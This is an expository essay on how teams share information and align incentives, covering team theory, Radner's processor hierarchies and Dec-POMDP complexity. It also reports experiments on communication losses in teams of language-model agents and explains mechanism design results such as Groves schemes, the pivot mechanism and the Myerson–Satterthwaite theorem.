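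Suppose survivors are at one of a hundred sites, and two robots each have a sensor that identifies the right site 80 per cent of the time. If a rescue needs both robots, sensors that always agree give an 80 per cent chance of success, while sensors that err independently give 0.8 × 0.8, or 64 per cent. If one robot is enough, independent sensors fail only when both are wrong, so they succeed 96 per cent of the time. Sensors that always agree would do only slightly better than 80 per cent, even if the second robot tried a different site. Garicano and Prat use this result to explain why armies give officers long common training while innovative firms look for varied backgrounds. It also makes more precise Sunstein's objection that diversity suits some group tasks and not others.

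### Finding the rules and paying for the information

All these comparisons assume that the organiser can find the best rules. Arrow warns that this is generally difficult because the unknowns are functions rather than numbers. A member with 20 possible signals and two possible actions has 2²⁰ possible rules, about a million, and two such members have about a trillion combinations. *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems* notes that the optimal rules are linear in Radner's quadratic problems with normally distributed uncertainty, like those of the two managers. But Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a manageable time.

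People may also fail to find good rules even when they could calculate them. *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* reports an experiment in which 60 business and government executives were asked to design an information system for an imaginary sugar plantation. Ten per cent recommended the optimal design. Few of the others made any calculations, and their rules of thumb were sometimes inconsistent with one another. Some designs collected information that nobody used, and others assumed that a decision maker would have facts that never reached that person. In some cases, using more information lowered the expected gross profit because the decisions were interdependent, much as the managers do worse when each follows the local market exactly. The theorem that information cannot hurt therefore does not guarantee that a team like this will avoid such losses.

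Teams of language models have similar difficulties. In *TeamGym*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026) took questions from law, finance, medicine and software engineering and identified a minimal set of facts needed to answer each one. They either gave all the facts to one model or split them among a team, with one fact per participant and a coordinator who questioned the participants in turn. Across eight models, the teams' success rate was 22.9 percentage points lower than that of a single model with all the facts. It fell by another 19.9 points when participants had to find their facts in long source documents. Splitting the facts would not hurt an ideally run team with unlimited messages, because every participant could pass its fact to the coordinator. These teams could read and write only a limited amount, so the 22.9-point gap may reflect both those limits and poor use of the messages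 they could send.

Team theory also leaves out the time and effort that an information structure requires, which Garicano and Prat consider its main weakness. At k = 1, pooling their information is worth 1/3 to the two managers, but the theory can't be used to calculate how much time and effort pooling would take. Economists who use the theory usually assume an amount, though since the 1990s some have derived it from models of how people read, calculate and communicate.

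## What does it cost a group to process information and pass it on?

One way to measure this work is to count the steps it takes. Radner (1993) did this for one of the simplest office jobs, adding up figures. In his model, as Garicano and Prat describe it, each *processor* (a clerk or a computer) adds one item per period to a running total. The item can be a report from outside the group or another processor's total.

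### Adding up sixteen reports

One processor needs 16 periods to add up 16 reports. Two processors can read eight reports each by the end of period 8, and in period 9 one adds the other's total to its own. Four processors, A, B, C and D, read four reports each. In period 5, A adds B's total to its own while C adds D's, and in period 6, A adds C's. Eight processors read two reports each and then need three rounds of merging, which reduce the number of separate totals from eight to four, then two, then one.

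| Processors | Periods reading reports | Periods merging totals | Total time | Items read by the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 16 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| **2** | 8 | 1 | 9 | 17 |
| **4** | 4 | 2 | 6 | 19 |
| **8** | 2 | 3 | 5 | 23 |
| **16** | 1 | 4 | 5 | 31 |

Doubling the number of processors halves the time spent reading reports but adds a round of merging. Going from one processor to two saves seven periods, from two to four saves three, from four to eight saves one, and from eight to 16 saves nothing. Each extra processor also adds to the group's work, because another processor has to read the total it produces.

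The time also depends on who does the merging. A conventional office might have four clerks who total four reports each and a manager who waits to add up their results. The clerks would need four periods and the manager four more, so five people would take eight periods, two more than the four processors in the table. Radner's fastest groups avoid this waiting because senior processors read raw reports too, and some of the lowest-ranking processors report straight to the top. In the group of eight, the top processor receives its first total from a processor with no subordinates and its last from one that has gathered the results of three others.

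Bolton and Dewatripont (1994) considered an office where new batches of data keep arriving, so that what matters is how many batches it can handle. With four reports in each batch, the possibilities include these:

| Arrangement | Periods to finish a batch | Periods between batches | Processor time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One processor** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Two readers, one of whom also merges** | 3 | 3 | 5 |
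| **Two readers and a manager who only merges** | 4 | 2 | 6 |

The arrangement with a separate manager looks like an ordinary hierarchy. It is no faster than a single processor on each batch, but it handles twice as many batches. Each link between two processors adds a period of reading, so the arrangement uses six periods of work on a job that one processor does in four.

Delay matters more when conditions change quickly. Van Zandt studied groups that must act on data that go out of date during processing. Garicano and Prat note that firms in his models would cut layers of management as their markets became more turbulent.

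### Common words and hard questions

People often have to learn a shared vocabulary before they can pass information on, unlike Radner's processors, which exchange numbers. Crémer, Garicano and Prat (2007) modelled this learning as a fixed cost of communication. In their example, a salesman describes a customer's problem to an engineer. The two can learn only a limited number of code words, and the engineer takes longer to find the problem when the word is vaguer.

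Suppose a machine can have four faults. Fault A causes 70 per cent of breakdowns, and B, C and D cause 10 per cent each. The salesman and the engineer have two code words, and the engineer must check every fault that a word covers. If each word covers two faults, the engineer always makes two checks. If one word means A and the other means "B, C or D", the average falls to 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 checks, so the better code has a precise word for the common fault and a vague one for the rare faults.

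A code that suits one department may work badly for another. If D causes 70 per cent of the breakdowns in a second department, that department's best code also averages 1.6 checks, but any code the two departments share averages at least 2. A shared code is therefore worth having only if the departments gain enough from passing work to each other.

Knowledge takes time to acquire, which gives firms a different reason for hierarchy. In the model of Garicano (2000), people choose which problems to learn to solve and pass the rest on to someone who knows more. At a help desk of ten people, for example, nine calls in ten might concern passwords and the tenth a server fault. If learning about servers takes a month, training everyone takes ten months of staff time, while training one specialist takes one. Training only the specialist saves nine months, but the others must then spend time explaining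 server calls to the specialist. People at the bottom of such an organisation solve the ordinary problems and pass the unusual ones up. When passing questions on takes less time, the people at the bottom don't need to know as much.

### Planning for everything a team might see

Everyone in these models follows a procedure that somebody has already designed. Finding a good procedure takes additional work, which grows quickly when a team must act many times. Computer scientists study this problem with the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP), the standard model of several agents who share a payoff, make their own observations and act over many time steps.

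*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) defines the problem for two agents. The world is in a state s, one of a finite set. Agent 1 chooses an action a₁ and agent 2 an action a₂, and the world moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂). The team receives a single reward, R(s, a₁, a₂, s′). Agent 1 then observes o₁ and agent 2 observes o₂, with joint probability O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′), and neither sees the other's observation. This repeats for T steps. Each agent needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every sequence of observations the agent might have made. Solving the problem means finding the pair of policies with the highest expected total reward.

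Goldman and Zilberstein use the example of two robots that must meet on a grid as soon as possible. Each can detect its own position but not the other's, and attempts to move sometimes fail, leaving the robot where it was. At every step, each robot must therefore act on an estimate of how far its partner has moved.

The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose that at each step a robot observes one of two things and then takes one of two actions. Over four steps, it could see 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 sequences of observations. A policy assigns one of the two actions to each sequence, so there are 2³⁰ possible policies, or about a billion. Two robots have about a billion billion pairs of policies. With one more step, the number of pairs rises to about 2 × 10³⁷.

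Bernstein and colleagues (2002) proved that no method can efficiently find the best of these pairs in every case. They showed that the problem is *NEXP-complete*, even for two agents with one goal and a limited number of steps. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in a time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem, and the NEXP-complete problems are the hardest in the class. Provably, no algorithm solves all cases of such a problem in *polynomial time*, meaning a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has proved this for the NP-hard problem of finding the best rules for a team that acts once. Rabinovich and colleagues (2003) showed that finding a nearly optimal plan is, in general, just as hard as finding the best one.

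These results depend on the observations being separate. If both robots always saw the whole grid, they could plan like a single agent, and standard methods solve that problem in polynomial time. The problem remains NEXP-complete if the robots' observations would together reveal the whole state but nobody combines them.

Goldman and Zilberstein identify restrictions that do make planning easier. The most useful ones require that neither robot's actions affect where the other goes or what it sees. If the two observations together also reveal the whole state, each robot can choose its move using only its current position and the time. On a grid of 100 squares over 20 steps, its policy then needs at most 2,000 entries, instead of one for every route it might have taken. A computer can quickly check a plan of that size, although finding the best one may still be hard. If the team's reward is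 also the sum of a separate reward for each robot, the problem splits into two single-agent problems. Goldman and Zilberstein also give polynomial-time algorithms for some teams that must reach a particular goal.

Letting the agents send messages can improve the team's results, but it does not reduce the worst-case difficulty of any class of problem that Goldman and Zilberstein studied. In their model, sending a message may count against the team's results, so the team must also plan when a message is worth sending. Designers of real systems usually rely on approximate plans or let the agents learn policies by trial and error.

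### Teams of language models with one fact each

Language models can skip this kind of planning and just talk to one another. Park and colleagues built TeamGym, the test described earlier, to measure how much is lost when they do. Their method depends on knowing exactly which facts a decision needs. They started with questions that had a reference answer, and used existing annotations and a model's reasoning to pick out candidate sentences, tables and blocks of code. Language models then checked that the candidates together supported the answer, and that removing any one of them left it unsupported. Park and colleagues call the facts that passed *pivotal information*.

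The questions came from 12 collections of documents, including contracts, company filings, medical records and software. The *communication gap* is the 22.9-point loss from dividing the pivotal facts among participants, whom a coordinator questions before deciding. The *retrieval gap* is the further 19.9-point loss when participants must find those facts in documents. Park and colleagues included only questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had solved at least once with all the facts. This ensured the questions were solvable, but it probably also inflated the single model's score slightly.

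Both gaps are cognition problems. The team has one payoff, so no participant gains by withholding a fact. Only the coordinator makes the final decision, so there are no separate final choices that have to match. The loss also shrinks when one model receives all the facts. That result alone would not show that the gaps are cognition problems, because replacing a team with one agent also removes any conflict of interest and any mismatch between the members' choices.

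Further experiments show several reasons why facts fail to reach the decision. Messages can be too short to hold them. When GPT-5.5 worked on two sets of legal questions, raising the limit on each message from 32 to 128 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) increased the success rate from 55.3 to 78.6 per cent. Doubling the limit again brought no further gain. Questions can also be too narrow. When one participant held several facts, a coordinator that asked about a specific point could miss the others. Listing the topics that the participant knew about reduced this problem.

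Irrelevant messages lowered success the most. In a test on tax questions, giving documents to participants who had no pivotal facts cut the team's success rate from 69.7 to 22.5 per cent, although the participants with pivotal facts received the same material as before. When Park and colleagues took a set of such conversations, deleted only the messages from participants without pivotal facts, and had the model decide again, success rose from 21.2 to 68.9 per cent. The decision makers had not ignored the irrelevant messages, whether because the transcript was too long or because the messages distracted or contradicted them. This differs from team theory, in which extra information cannot hurt because the team can ignore it.

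### What training changed

Park and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, by rewarding teams only for the quality of the final decision. In one experiment they trained the coordinator and the participants together on questions about contracts. The average score on validation questions rose from 12.0 to 22.4 per cent. Although the reward did not directly depend on how the coordinator asked questions, it went from questioning every participant in 81 per cent of cases to doing so in all of them, and its questions became slightly shorter.

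The habit of asking everyone carried over to questions about company mergers, but the score there rose only from 5.1 to 5.6 per cent, so hearing from everyone evidently wasn't enough for those decisions.

A second experiment had no coordinator, and each speaker chose who spoke next. Training raised the score on one set of financial questions from 21.9 to 41.1 per cent. On another set, where the teams were larger than those used in training on that material, the score rose from 33.5 to 41.1 per cent. To find the source of the improvement, Park and colleagues combined the untrained model's conversations with the trained model's final decisions, and the trained model's conversations with the untrained model's final decisions. On the validation questions, the trained model's conversations added about 7 points, while its final decisions made no clear difference.

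On the larger teams, more participants spoke after training, but the share of pivotal facts they mentioned did not clearly increase. Part of these teams' improvement came from finishing more of their decisions. Each experiment used a single training run, so the size of these gains is uncertain.

### Where a conversation loses information

*The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at conversations between two agents. It builds on *The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson and colleagues, 2025), which gave two copies of a model complementary parts of a maze and compared them with one copy that saw all of it. *The Collaboration Tax* extends the comparison to 32 puzzles and 11 models. On average, pairs scored 28 per cent lower than a single copy with all the information. Weaker models lost about half of their solo score, and the strongest lost much less. Two of the stronger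 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, did slightly better in pairs on one type of puzzle.

An additional test shows what the partner contributes to the loss. Sun and colleagues gave one agent both partial views, in the same form in which a pair would receive them, so that it had to combine them without any conversation. The scores run from 0 to 1:

| Type of puzzle | One agent, whole puzzle | One agent, both partial views | Two agents, one view each |
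|---|---|---|---|
| **Spatial**, such as mazes | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| **Relational**, such as family trees | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| **Constraints**, such as timetables | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

A single agent loses little when it combines the views. Most of the loss appears only when different agents hold the views, so the models can do the reasoning but fail to tell each other the facts.

Sun and colleagues trace the failures to four stages of a conversation:

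- **Grounding.** An agent states something that neither view supports. In one street-map puzzle, an agent swapped rows and columns when it listed its walls. Its partner never questioned the list, and the pair planned a route around walls that were not there.
- **Querying.** Neither agent asks for what it lacks. Two agents with a logic puzzle took turns announcing clues and never asked a specific question, and got one of 12 answers right.
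- **Integration.** The agents never write down the combined picture. One pair ended a maze after agreeing on a single move.
- **Re-derivation.** An agent accepts an answer without working it out again. In one maze, an agent marked a square as a wall on its combined map, then listed the same square as open on its route, and ended the conversation before its partner could check.

Two thirds of the failed conversations went wrong at two or more stages, and none failed at integration alone. A language model labelled the stages at which each conversation failed. Its labels agreed substantially with those of four human experts on the first three stages and moderately on re-derivation.

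Sun and colleagues tested whether the stages cause the loss by adding an instruction for each one. Agents had to cite the source of every claim, ask their partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and recompute the partner's result before finishing. Together the instructions recovered about 38 per cent of the loss, with a margin of error of 14 points. The conversations took fewer turns, though the messages were longer. Without the instruction to recompute, the recovery fell to about 10 per cent.

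Sun and colleagues call the whole loss a cost of coordination, in the broad sense of the word. Most of it is a cognition problem, because both agents receive the same score and one agent with both views recovers 93 to 99 per cent of its full result. But some of it is a coordination problem in the narrow sense. For example, two agents that count a maze's rows from opposite ends could use either system, as long as both used the same one. Sun and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles with several equivalent notations, so their figures include losses of this kind.

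### When more agents help

These experiments make communication necessary by splitting up facts that one model could have held. In practice, people use several agents because a task seems too large for one. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested when this works. An extended version of the study covered 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with the same tools and roughly the same total amount of reasoning for single agents and teams. On average, teams did almost exactly as well as single agents, but results varied enormously between tasks.

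Single agents succeeded 34.9 per cent of the time on financial analysis, compared with 63.1 per cent for teams with a central coordinator. In a team, one agent could read regulatory news while another studied company filings and a third assessed operations. On a planning task in the game Minecraft, single agents succeeded 56.8 per cent of the time and teams between 17.0 and 34.6 per cent. An agent working alone looks up the recipe for a wall, moves the materials and crafts it. A team would assign one member to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, which left less of the fixed budget for crafting.

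This resembles Radner's arithmetic. Sixteen reports can go to different processors because each can be read without the others. Crafting steps must be done in order, so extra agents save little time but still must exchange messages. Single agents averaged 7 turns of reasoning per task, centrally coordinated teams 28, and teams that combined a coordinator with direct discussion 44. The losses are again cognition problems, because the agents work on one task with one measure of success, and a single agent with the same resources avoids them.

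Kim and colleagues also measured how errors spread. Agents working independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a central coordinator. Amplification here means the extra work that errors caused, estimated from records of the agents' work, so the first figure does not mean 17 times as many wrong answers. Independent teams failed 63.0 per cent of all tasks, about 1.2 times the 53.4 per cent that single agents failed.

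The independent teams did badly partly because the system joined their answers together and nobody checked them. They left out previously established information in 24.1 per cent of cases, compared with 8.3 per cent for centrally coordinated teams. But checking also takes time and messages, and across all the tasks the centrally coordinated teams succeeded about as often as single agents.

The best predictor of a team's value was how well one agent did alone. Kim and colleagues estimated that once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks, adding others tends to make the result worse. The later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), reports that this threshold correctly predicted the effect of a team in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark (94 per cent) on two further benchmarks. It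 describes the threshold as a practical rule for choosing a system, not a universal principle.

That caution is justified, because the 45 per cent figure comes from a statistical model of only six benchmarks. It relies on a link between the single agent's score and the effect of adding agents, and this link weakens once the analysis allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark. The pattern also has exceptions in both directions. On a set of office tasks, single agents succeeded 62.9 per cent of the time, yet teams that discussed their work reached 66.4 per cent. On a set of command-line tasks, single agents succeeded only 34.4 per cent of the time, and central coordination reduced that to 27.8 per cent.

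## Can rules and payments make self-interested agents serve a common goal?

Unlike members of the teams considered so far, people in many organisations can gain by lying or shirking. In his economics Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) recalls his first job, as a planner at the Finnish conglomerate Ahlstrom. He had to collect data from its 20 to 30 factories for a huge mathematical model to help top management decide where to invest. The factory staff wanted to know which numbers would get their own plans enough money. Data came in slowly, Holmström grew worried that people were gaming the model, and after some months he suggested abandoning it.

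The factories had *hidden information*. They knew things about their own operations that headquarters did not, and they could gain by misreporting them. A cooperation problem can also come from *hidden actions*, when nobody else can observe how hard a person works and that person would rather do less. Economists call this *moral hazard*. Payments can help with both problems, but they have to reward honest reporting in the first case and effort in the second.

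### Sharing what a team produces

Suppose two people work together and each chooses a level of effort, e. Their output is the sum of their efforts, e₁ + e₂, and they split it equally. Each person's payoff is their half of the output minus e²/2, where e is their own effort, so the deduction for each extra bit of effort is larger than for the last. Everyone can see the total output but not who contributed what.

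The joint surplus is the output minus both people's effort costs. It is largest when each chooses an effort of 1, which gives an output of 2, costs of ½ each and a surplus of 1. But each person receives only half of what an extra bit of effort produces and bears its whole cost. Person 1's payoff is (e₁ + e₂)/2 − e₁²/2, which is highest at e₁ = ½ whatever person 2 does. Person 2 faces the same choice, so both choose ½. Output falls to 1, each person's effort cost is ⅛, and the surplus is 0.75.

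In the earlier rescue robot example, giving each robot half of the joint payoff solved the shirking problem because that payoff included the battery power a shirking robot saved. Here the two people share the output but not the burden of effort, which a firm cannot easily divide among its staff the way it can divide revenue.

The loss grows with the size of the group. If ten people share the output equally, each keeps a tenth of what they add and chooses an effort of 1/10. Their total output is still 1, and their surplus is 0.95 out of a possible 5. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts*, Rasmusen and Zenger (1990) likewise find that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when an employer sees only the joint output. They report that data from the US Current Population Survey fit this result.

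Unequal shares do not help the pair. If person 1 keeps everything, person 1 works at the efficient level, person 2 does nothing, and the surplus drops to 0.5. A rule could also add bonuses and fines that depend on total output. Holmström (1982) proved in *Moral Hazard in Teams* that no such rule can make efficient effort a Nash equilibrium if it is *budget-balanced*, meaning that payments to members always add up to exactly the total output.

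*Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) sets out the proof, which the pair's numbers illustrate. Suppose both people work at the efficient level of 1. If one cuts back to 0.9, that person saves 0.095 in effort costs and output falls from 2 to 1.9. To deter this, the rule must cut the shirker's pay by at least 0.095 whenever output is 1.9. But either person could have caused that drop, so the rule must cut both people's pay by at least 0.095, or 0.19 in total. A budget-balanced rule can cut their total pay by no more than the 0.1 drop in output, so at least one of them would gain by shirking.

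The proof also covers rules with sudden jumps in pay. It assumes that output rises smoothly with each person's effort, that everyone contributes something at the efficient point, and that each extra pound is worth the same to the person who receives it. The last assumption excludes *risk aversion*, the preference for a guaranteed sum over a gamble with the same average payoff.

### An owner who can keep the output

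The pair can reach the efficient result if somebody outside the team is entitled to part of the output. Suppose an owner pays each worker a bonus of 0.75 if output reaches 2, and nothing otherwise. A worker who expects the other to choose 1 gets 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25 by doing the same. Doing less brings no bonus, so the worker gets at most zero. Both work fully, and the owner keeps the remaining 0.5.

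Alchian and Demsetz argued in 1972 that firms exist to monitor people who work in teams. As VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains, Holmström's answer was that shareholders are useful even if they monitor nobody, because their claim on the profit means the team need not share out everything it makes. Without an owner, the workers could promise to destroy the output if they missed the target, but once they had produced 1.9, they would both prefer to divide it.

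The bonus scheme also has weaknesses. If one worker expects the other to do nothing, reaching the target alone would cost 2 in effort for a bonus of 0.75, so both doing nothing is also a Nash equilibrium. The pair now has a coordination problem. The owner also earns more if one worker falls slightly short (1.9) than if the team succeeds (0.5). A dishonest owner could secretly pay one worker 0.7 to work at 0.9, and the owner and that worker would both gain at the other worker's expense.

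Risk aversion changes which payment schemes work. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that when workers are risk-averse, schemes in which an outsider keeps some of the money do not generally produce efficient effort, but some budget-balanced schemes now can. The most effective is what Rasmusen calls a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one member when output is low and gives the penalties to the member who is spared, so the money stays in the team. If nobody knows in advance who will be spared, shirking becomes a gamble that risk-averse workers will avoid.

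### Better evidence and stronger incentives

Another way to deal with hidden actions is to measure them better. If each person's effort were visible, the pair could pay each member for their own contribution. Usually there is only indirect evidence, and Holmström and Steven Shavell worked out in 1979 when it is worth using. Under their *informativeness principle*, a contract should use an additional measure if and only if that measure adds information about what the person did.

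Holmström illustrates this with burglary insurance. If good locks make a break-in less likely but do not affect how much a burglar takes, a break-in is evidence of poor locks, but the size of the loss adds no further evidence. The policyholder should therefore pay a fixed amount towards any burglary, and the insurer should cover the rest, however large it is. The same principle can justify paying a manager partly according to how the firm does compared with its rivals, because a bad year for the whole industry suggests that the manager was unlucky. But comparing people who work together can discourage them from helping one another or encourage them to collude.

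An owner needs no such evidence to motivate someone who works alone and is indifferent to risk. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016) describes a *franchise contract*, in which the worker pays the owner a fixed fee and keeps everything else, including the full value of any extra output. A risk-averse worker would dislike bearing all the risk, so the best contract weakens the incentive somewhat to provide some insurance.

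There is good evidence that pay affects effort. When a car-glass company switched from fixed wages to pay per piece, output per worker rose by 44 per cent. About half of the rise came from the average worker doing more, and the rest from more productive people choosing to work there. A field experiment in a tree-planting firm found gains of more than 20 per cent from the same change. Both firms could easily count each worker's output, but much other work is harder to measure.

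Holmström became sceptical of strong financial incentives inside firms, saying they can be "very dysfunctional". At the bank Wells Fargo, sales bonuses led some managers to sell phony accounts. Holmström also considers his early proposal at Ahlstrom a failure. He wanted factories to pay for the money they borrowed from headquarters, at a price set partly by something like a market. He now thinks attempts to bring the market inside a firm are generally misguided.

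### Paying people to report honestly

Hidden information makes it hard even to identify the best decision. Groves traces the problem to the debate about planned economies in which Hayek took part. A planning bureau that gives detailed orders depends on the accuracy of a vast number of reports, while one that lets local managers decide has to motivate them to decide in the public interest.

Leonid Hurwicz gave economists a general way to study such arrangements. In 1960 he defined a *mechanism* as a game in which people send messages and a fixed rule turns every possible set of messages into an outcome (*Asymmetric information and economic institutions*, 2007, a public summary of that year's Nobel Prize in economics). Auctions, elections and company budget rounds are all mechanisms. In 1972 he added the idea of *incentive compatibility*, which means that reporting honestly is in each person's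 own interest.

In *Incentives in Teams*, Groves (1973) looked for payments that would make a company's divisions behave like a team in the sense of Marschak and Radner. The head of the company makes a decision that affects every division, such as which one gets a scarce machine, but must rely on their managers for information. Each manager wants to maximize their own division's profit and may lie to do so.

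Groves first considers two familiar pay schemes. One pays a wage to managers who do the right thing and sacks the rest, but this works only if the head already knows what the right thing is. The other gives each manager a share of the company's total profit. This works in Groves's model, even with a 1 per cent share, because the managers give up nothing personally whichever decision they make. In Holmström's team, by contrast, workers put in all of their own effort but get only a share of what it produces. However, profit sharing also lowers managers' pay when their colleagues make bad decisions.

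Groves's scheme pays each manager their own division's profit, plus the profit the head expects the other divisions to make, minus a fixed charge. Suppose a machine would earn 60 in division A and 80 in division B, and the head gives it to whichever manager reports the higher figure. If managers receive only their own division's profit, A's manager will claim 100, get the machine and gain 60. Under Groves's scheme, if A's manager tells the truth, B gets the machine and A's manager is paid B's expected profit of 80, before the charge. Claiming 100 would win A the machine, but its manager would receive only 60 before the charge. The charge is the same either way, so it does not affect the choice.

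In effect, each manager's reward rises and falls with the whole company's profit, but the decisions other managers make after the head has acted no longer affect that reward. The head can calculate the payments from the managers' reports alone, without checking them. Groves proves that honest reporting is then a Nash equilibrium if the divisions affect one another only through the head's decision and no division's private information gives clues about another's.

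He applied this to the exchange of prices and demands he had studied with Radner, in which enterprises tell a resource manager how much they would buy. The payments that keep the enterprises honest can be expressed as prices for the resource. These prices generally differ between enterprises, and if the enterprises are all alike, the price per unit falls as an enterprise takes more.

### The revelation principle

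Designers could try countless mechanisms with complicated rounds of offers and messages. The *revelation principle* shows that they can limit their search to *direct* mechanisms, in which each person reports their private information, and only those where honesty is an equilibrium. Allan Gibbard formulated the first version in 1973, and Roger Myerson and others extended it later in the decade.

*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) illustrates the argument with a sale in which the seller and buyer name prices at the same time, and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. Suppose each person's value for the object is equally likely to be anything from £0 to £100, and each knows only their own. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for two thirds of their value plus £25, and the buyer offers two thirds of theirs plus £8.33. If the object is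 worth £20 to the seller and £80 to the buyer, they name £38.33 and £61.67, and trade at £50.

Now suppose they report their values privately to a computer, which works out those same two prices and carries out the sale. If they report £20 and £80, they again trade at £50. The seller cannot gain by lying, because a false report would make the computer use a price that the seller could have named in the original sale but chose not to. The same construction works for any equilibrium of any mechanism, so if no honest direct mechanism can achieve some result, no mechanism can.

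The principle does not guarantee that people will settle on the honest equilibrium. Many mechanisms have several equilibria, and some are much worse than others. In sales where both sides name a price, for example, some equilibria can involve very little trade. In a 1977 paper that founded *implementation theory*, Eric Maskin gave the first general answer to when a designer can make every equilibrium a good one.

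### A project that two people want and one opposes

Under the *pivot mechanism*, a variant of Groves's scheme, each person does best by reporting honestly, whatever the others report. Suppose three people are deciding whether to build a road. After subtracting their shares of the cost, Ann values it at 40 and Bob at 30, while Carl would lose 50. The group builds the road if the reported values add up to more than zero. Anyone whose report changes the decision pays the amount by which the others together preferred the opposite decision. Here the honest values add up to 20, so the group builds the road.

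| | Value of the road | Others' total | Decision without this person | Payment | Final gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann** | 40 | −20 | No road | 20 | 20 |
| **Bob** | 30 | −10 | No road | 10 | 20 |
| **Carl** | −50 | 70 | Road | 0 | −50 |

As long as the road goes ahead, Ann pays the same amount whatever she reports. Reporting 100 would change nothing, and if she reported less than 20, the road would be stopped and she would lose her gain of 20. Bob is in the same position, except that he would have to report less than 10 to stop the road. Carl could stop it by claiming a loss of more than 70, but he would then have to pay 70 to avoid a loss of 50.

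Honesty is a dominant strategy because each person's payment equals the harm they do to the others. *Incentive-based Decentralization* describes this as the guiding principle for mechanisms of this kind and gives the example of the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays what the object was worth to the person who would otherwise have got it. Someone who values a painting at £100 and bids honestly against a rival's £70 wins and pays £70. No other bid would lower that price, and a bid below £70 would lose the painting.

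The 30 that Ann and Bob pay between them has to leave the group, so the three people together end up with 20 − 30 = −10, which is worse than having no road. Returning the money in equal shares would undermine the incentive to report truthfully. Ann could then report 25 instead of 40. The road would still be built, but Bob's payment would rise from 10 to 25. This would raise each person's refund from 10 to 15, so Ann would gain 5.

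Carl loses 50 and gets no compensation, so some authority would have to make him take part. Two people can also manipulate the mechanism by both lying. If Ann and Bob each report 100, either report alone would be enough to get the road built, so neither of them pays anything.

### What no mechanism can do

Many groups cannot use payments. In an election, people report only how they rank the options. Suppose seven people each vote for one of three candidates, with ties going to the candidate whose name comes first in the alphabet. Three vote for Adams and three for Brown. The last voter prefers Clark, then Brown, then Adams. An honest vote for Clark leaves a tie that Adams wins, so this voter does better by voting for Brown.

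Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that every reasonable voting rule has this weakness. *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* presents their theorem for rules that always pick a single winner from three or more options, which voters may rank in any order. If every option can win under some set of votes, and no voter can ever gain by misreporting their preferences, then the rule must be a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins.

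A group can get round the theorem if it can drop one of the theorem's assumptions. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. With more than two, it may be possible to rule out some preferences. Suppose three people must agree on a budget, their ideal figures are £10, £20 and £60, and each prefers a budget closer to their own ideal. If each person reports an ideal figure and the group adopts the middle one, it spends £20 if everyone is honest. The person who wants £60 cannot raise that figure by claiming to want £100, and the person who wants £10 cannot lower it by claiming to want £0. The pivot mechanism also restricts preferences, because it assumes that everyone can express the value of each option as a sum of money.

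Payments have a different limit, even in a sale between two people. Myerson and Satterthwaite consider a seller and a buyer of one indivisible object, each of whom knows only their own value for it. The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within a range that overlaps the other's. Neither is risk-averse, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider contributes money. Under these conditions, no mechanism can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

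Each side gains by exaggerating a little. In the split-the-difference sale, a seller who values the item at £20 but asks for £21 loses only sales worth less than £1 and gets 50p more in every other sale. The buyer has a similar reason to offer too little.

One could remove this temptation by charging the buyer the seller's reported value and paying the seller the buyer's. Both would then report honestly, as in the Vickrey auction. But if the seller's value were £20 and the buyer's £80, the buyer would pay £20 and the seller would receive £80, so an outsider would have to provide £60, the whole gain from the trade. With values spread evenly from £0 to £100, the subsidy would average £16.67 per attempted sale, and Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no efficient mechanism can work with a smaller average subsidy.

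Without a subsidy, the best available mechanism produces a sale only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least £25. The split-the-difference sale achieves this in the equilibrium described above. 44 per cent of the sales that would benefit both sides don't happen, but only 16 per cent of the possible gain is lost, because the missed sales are those that would produce the smallest gains.

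The result depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value is either £1 or £4 and the buyer's is either £0 or £3, each with equal probability, they can trade at £2 whenever both are willing. Myerson and Satterthwaite also note that d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet had found efficient mechanisms that need no subsidy, but some people may expect to lose by taking part. A company can sometimes impose such a mechanism on its divisions, but two strangers are free to refuse it.

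Large markets have less of this problem. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) cites a series of results showing that trade becomes almost fully efficient as the numbers of buyers and sellers grow, because each person then has little influence on the price. The paper itself shows that even two people can sometimes trade efficiently if the value they place on the object depends on their wealth. This result assumes that people want the object more as they become richer, and that their private information does not affect their preferences too strongly.

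### Cooperation without a designer

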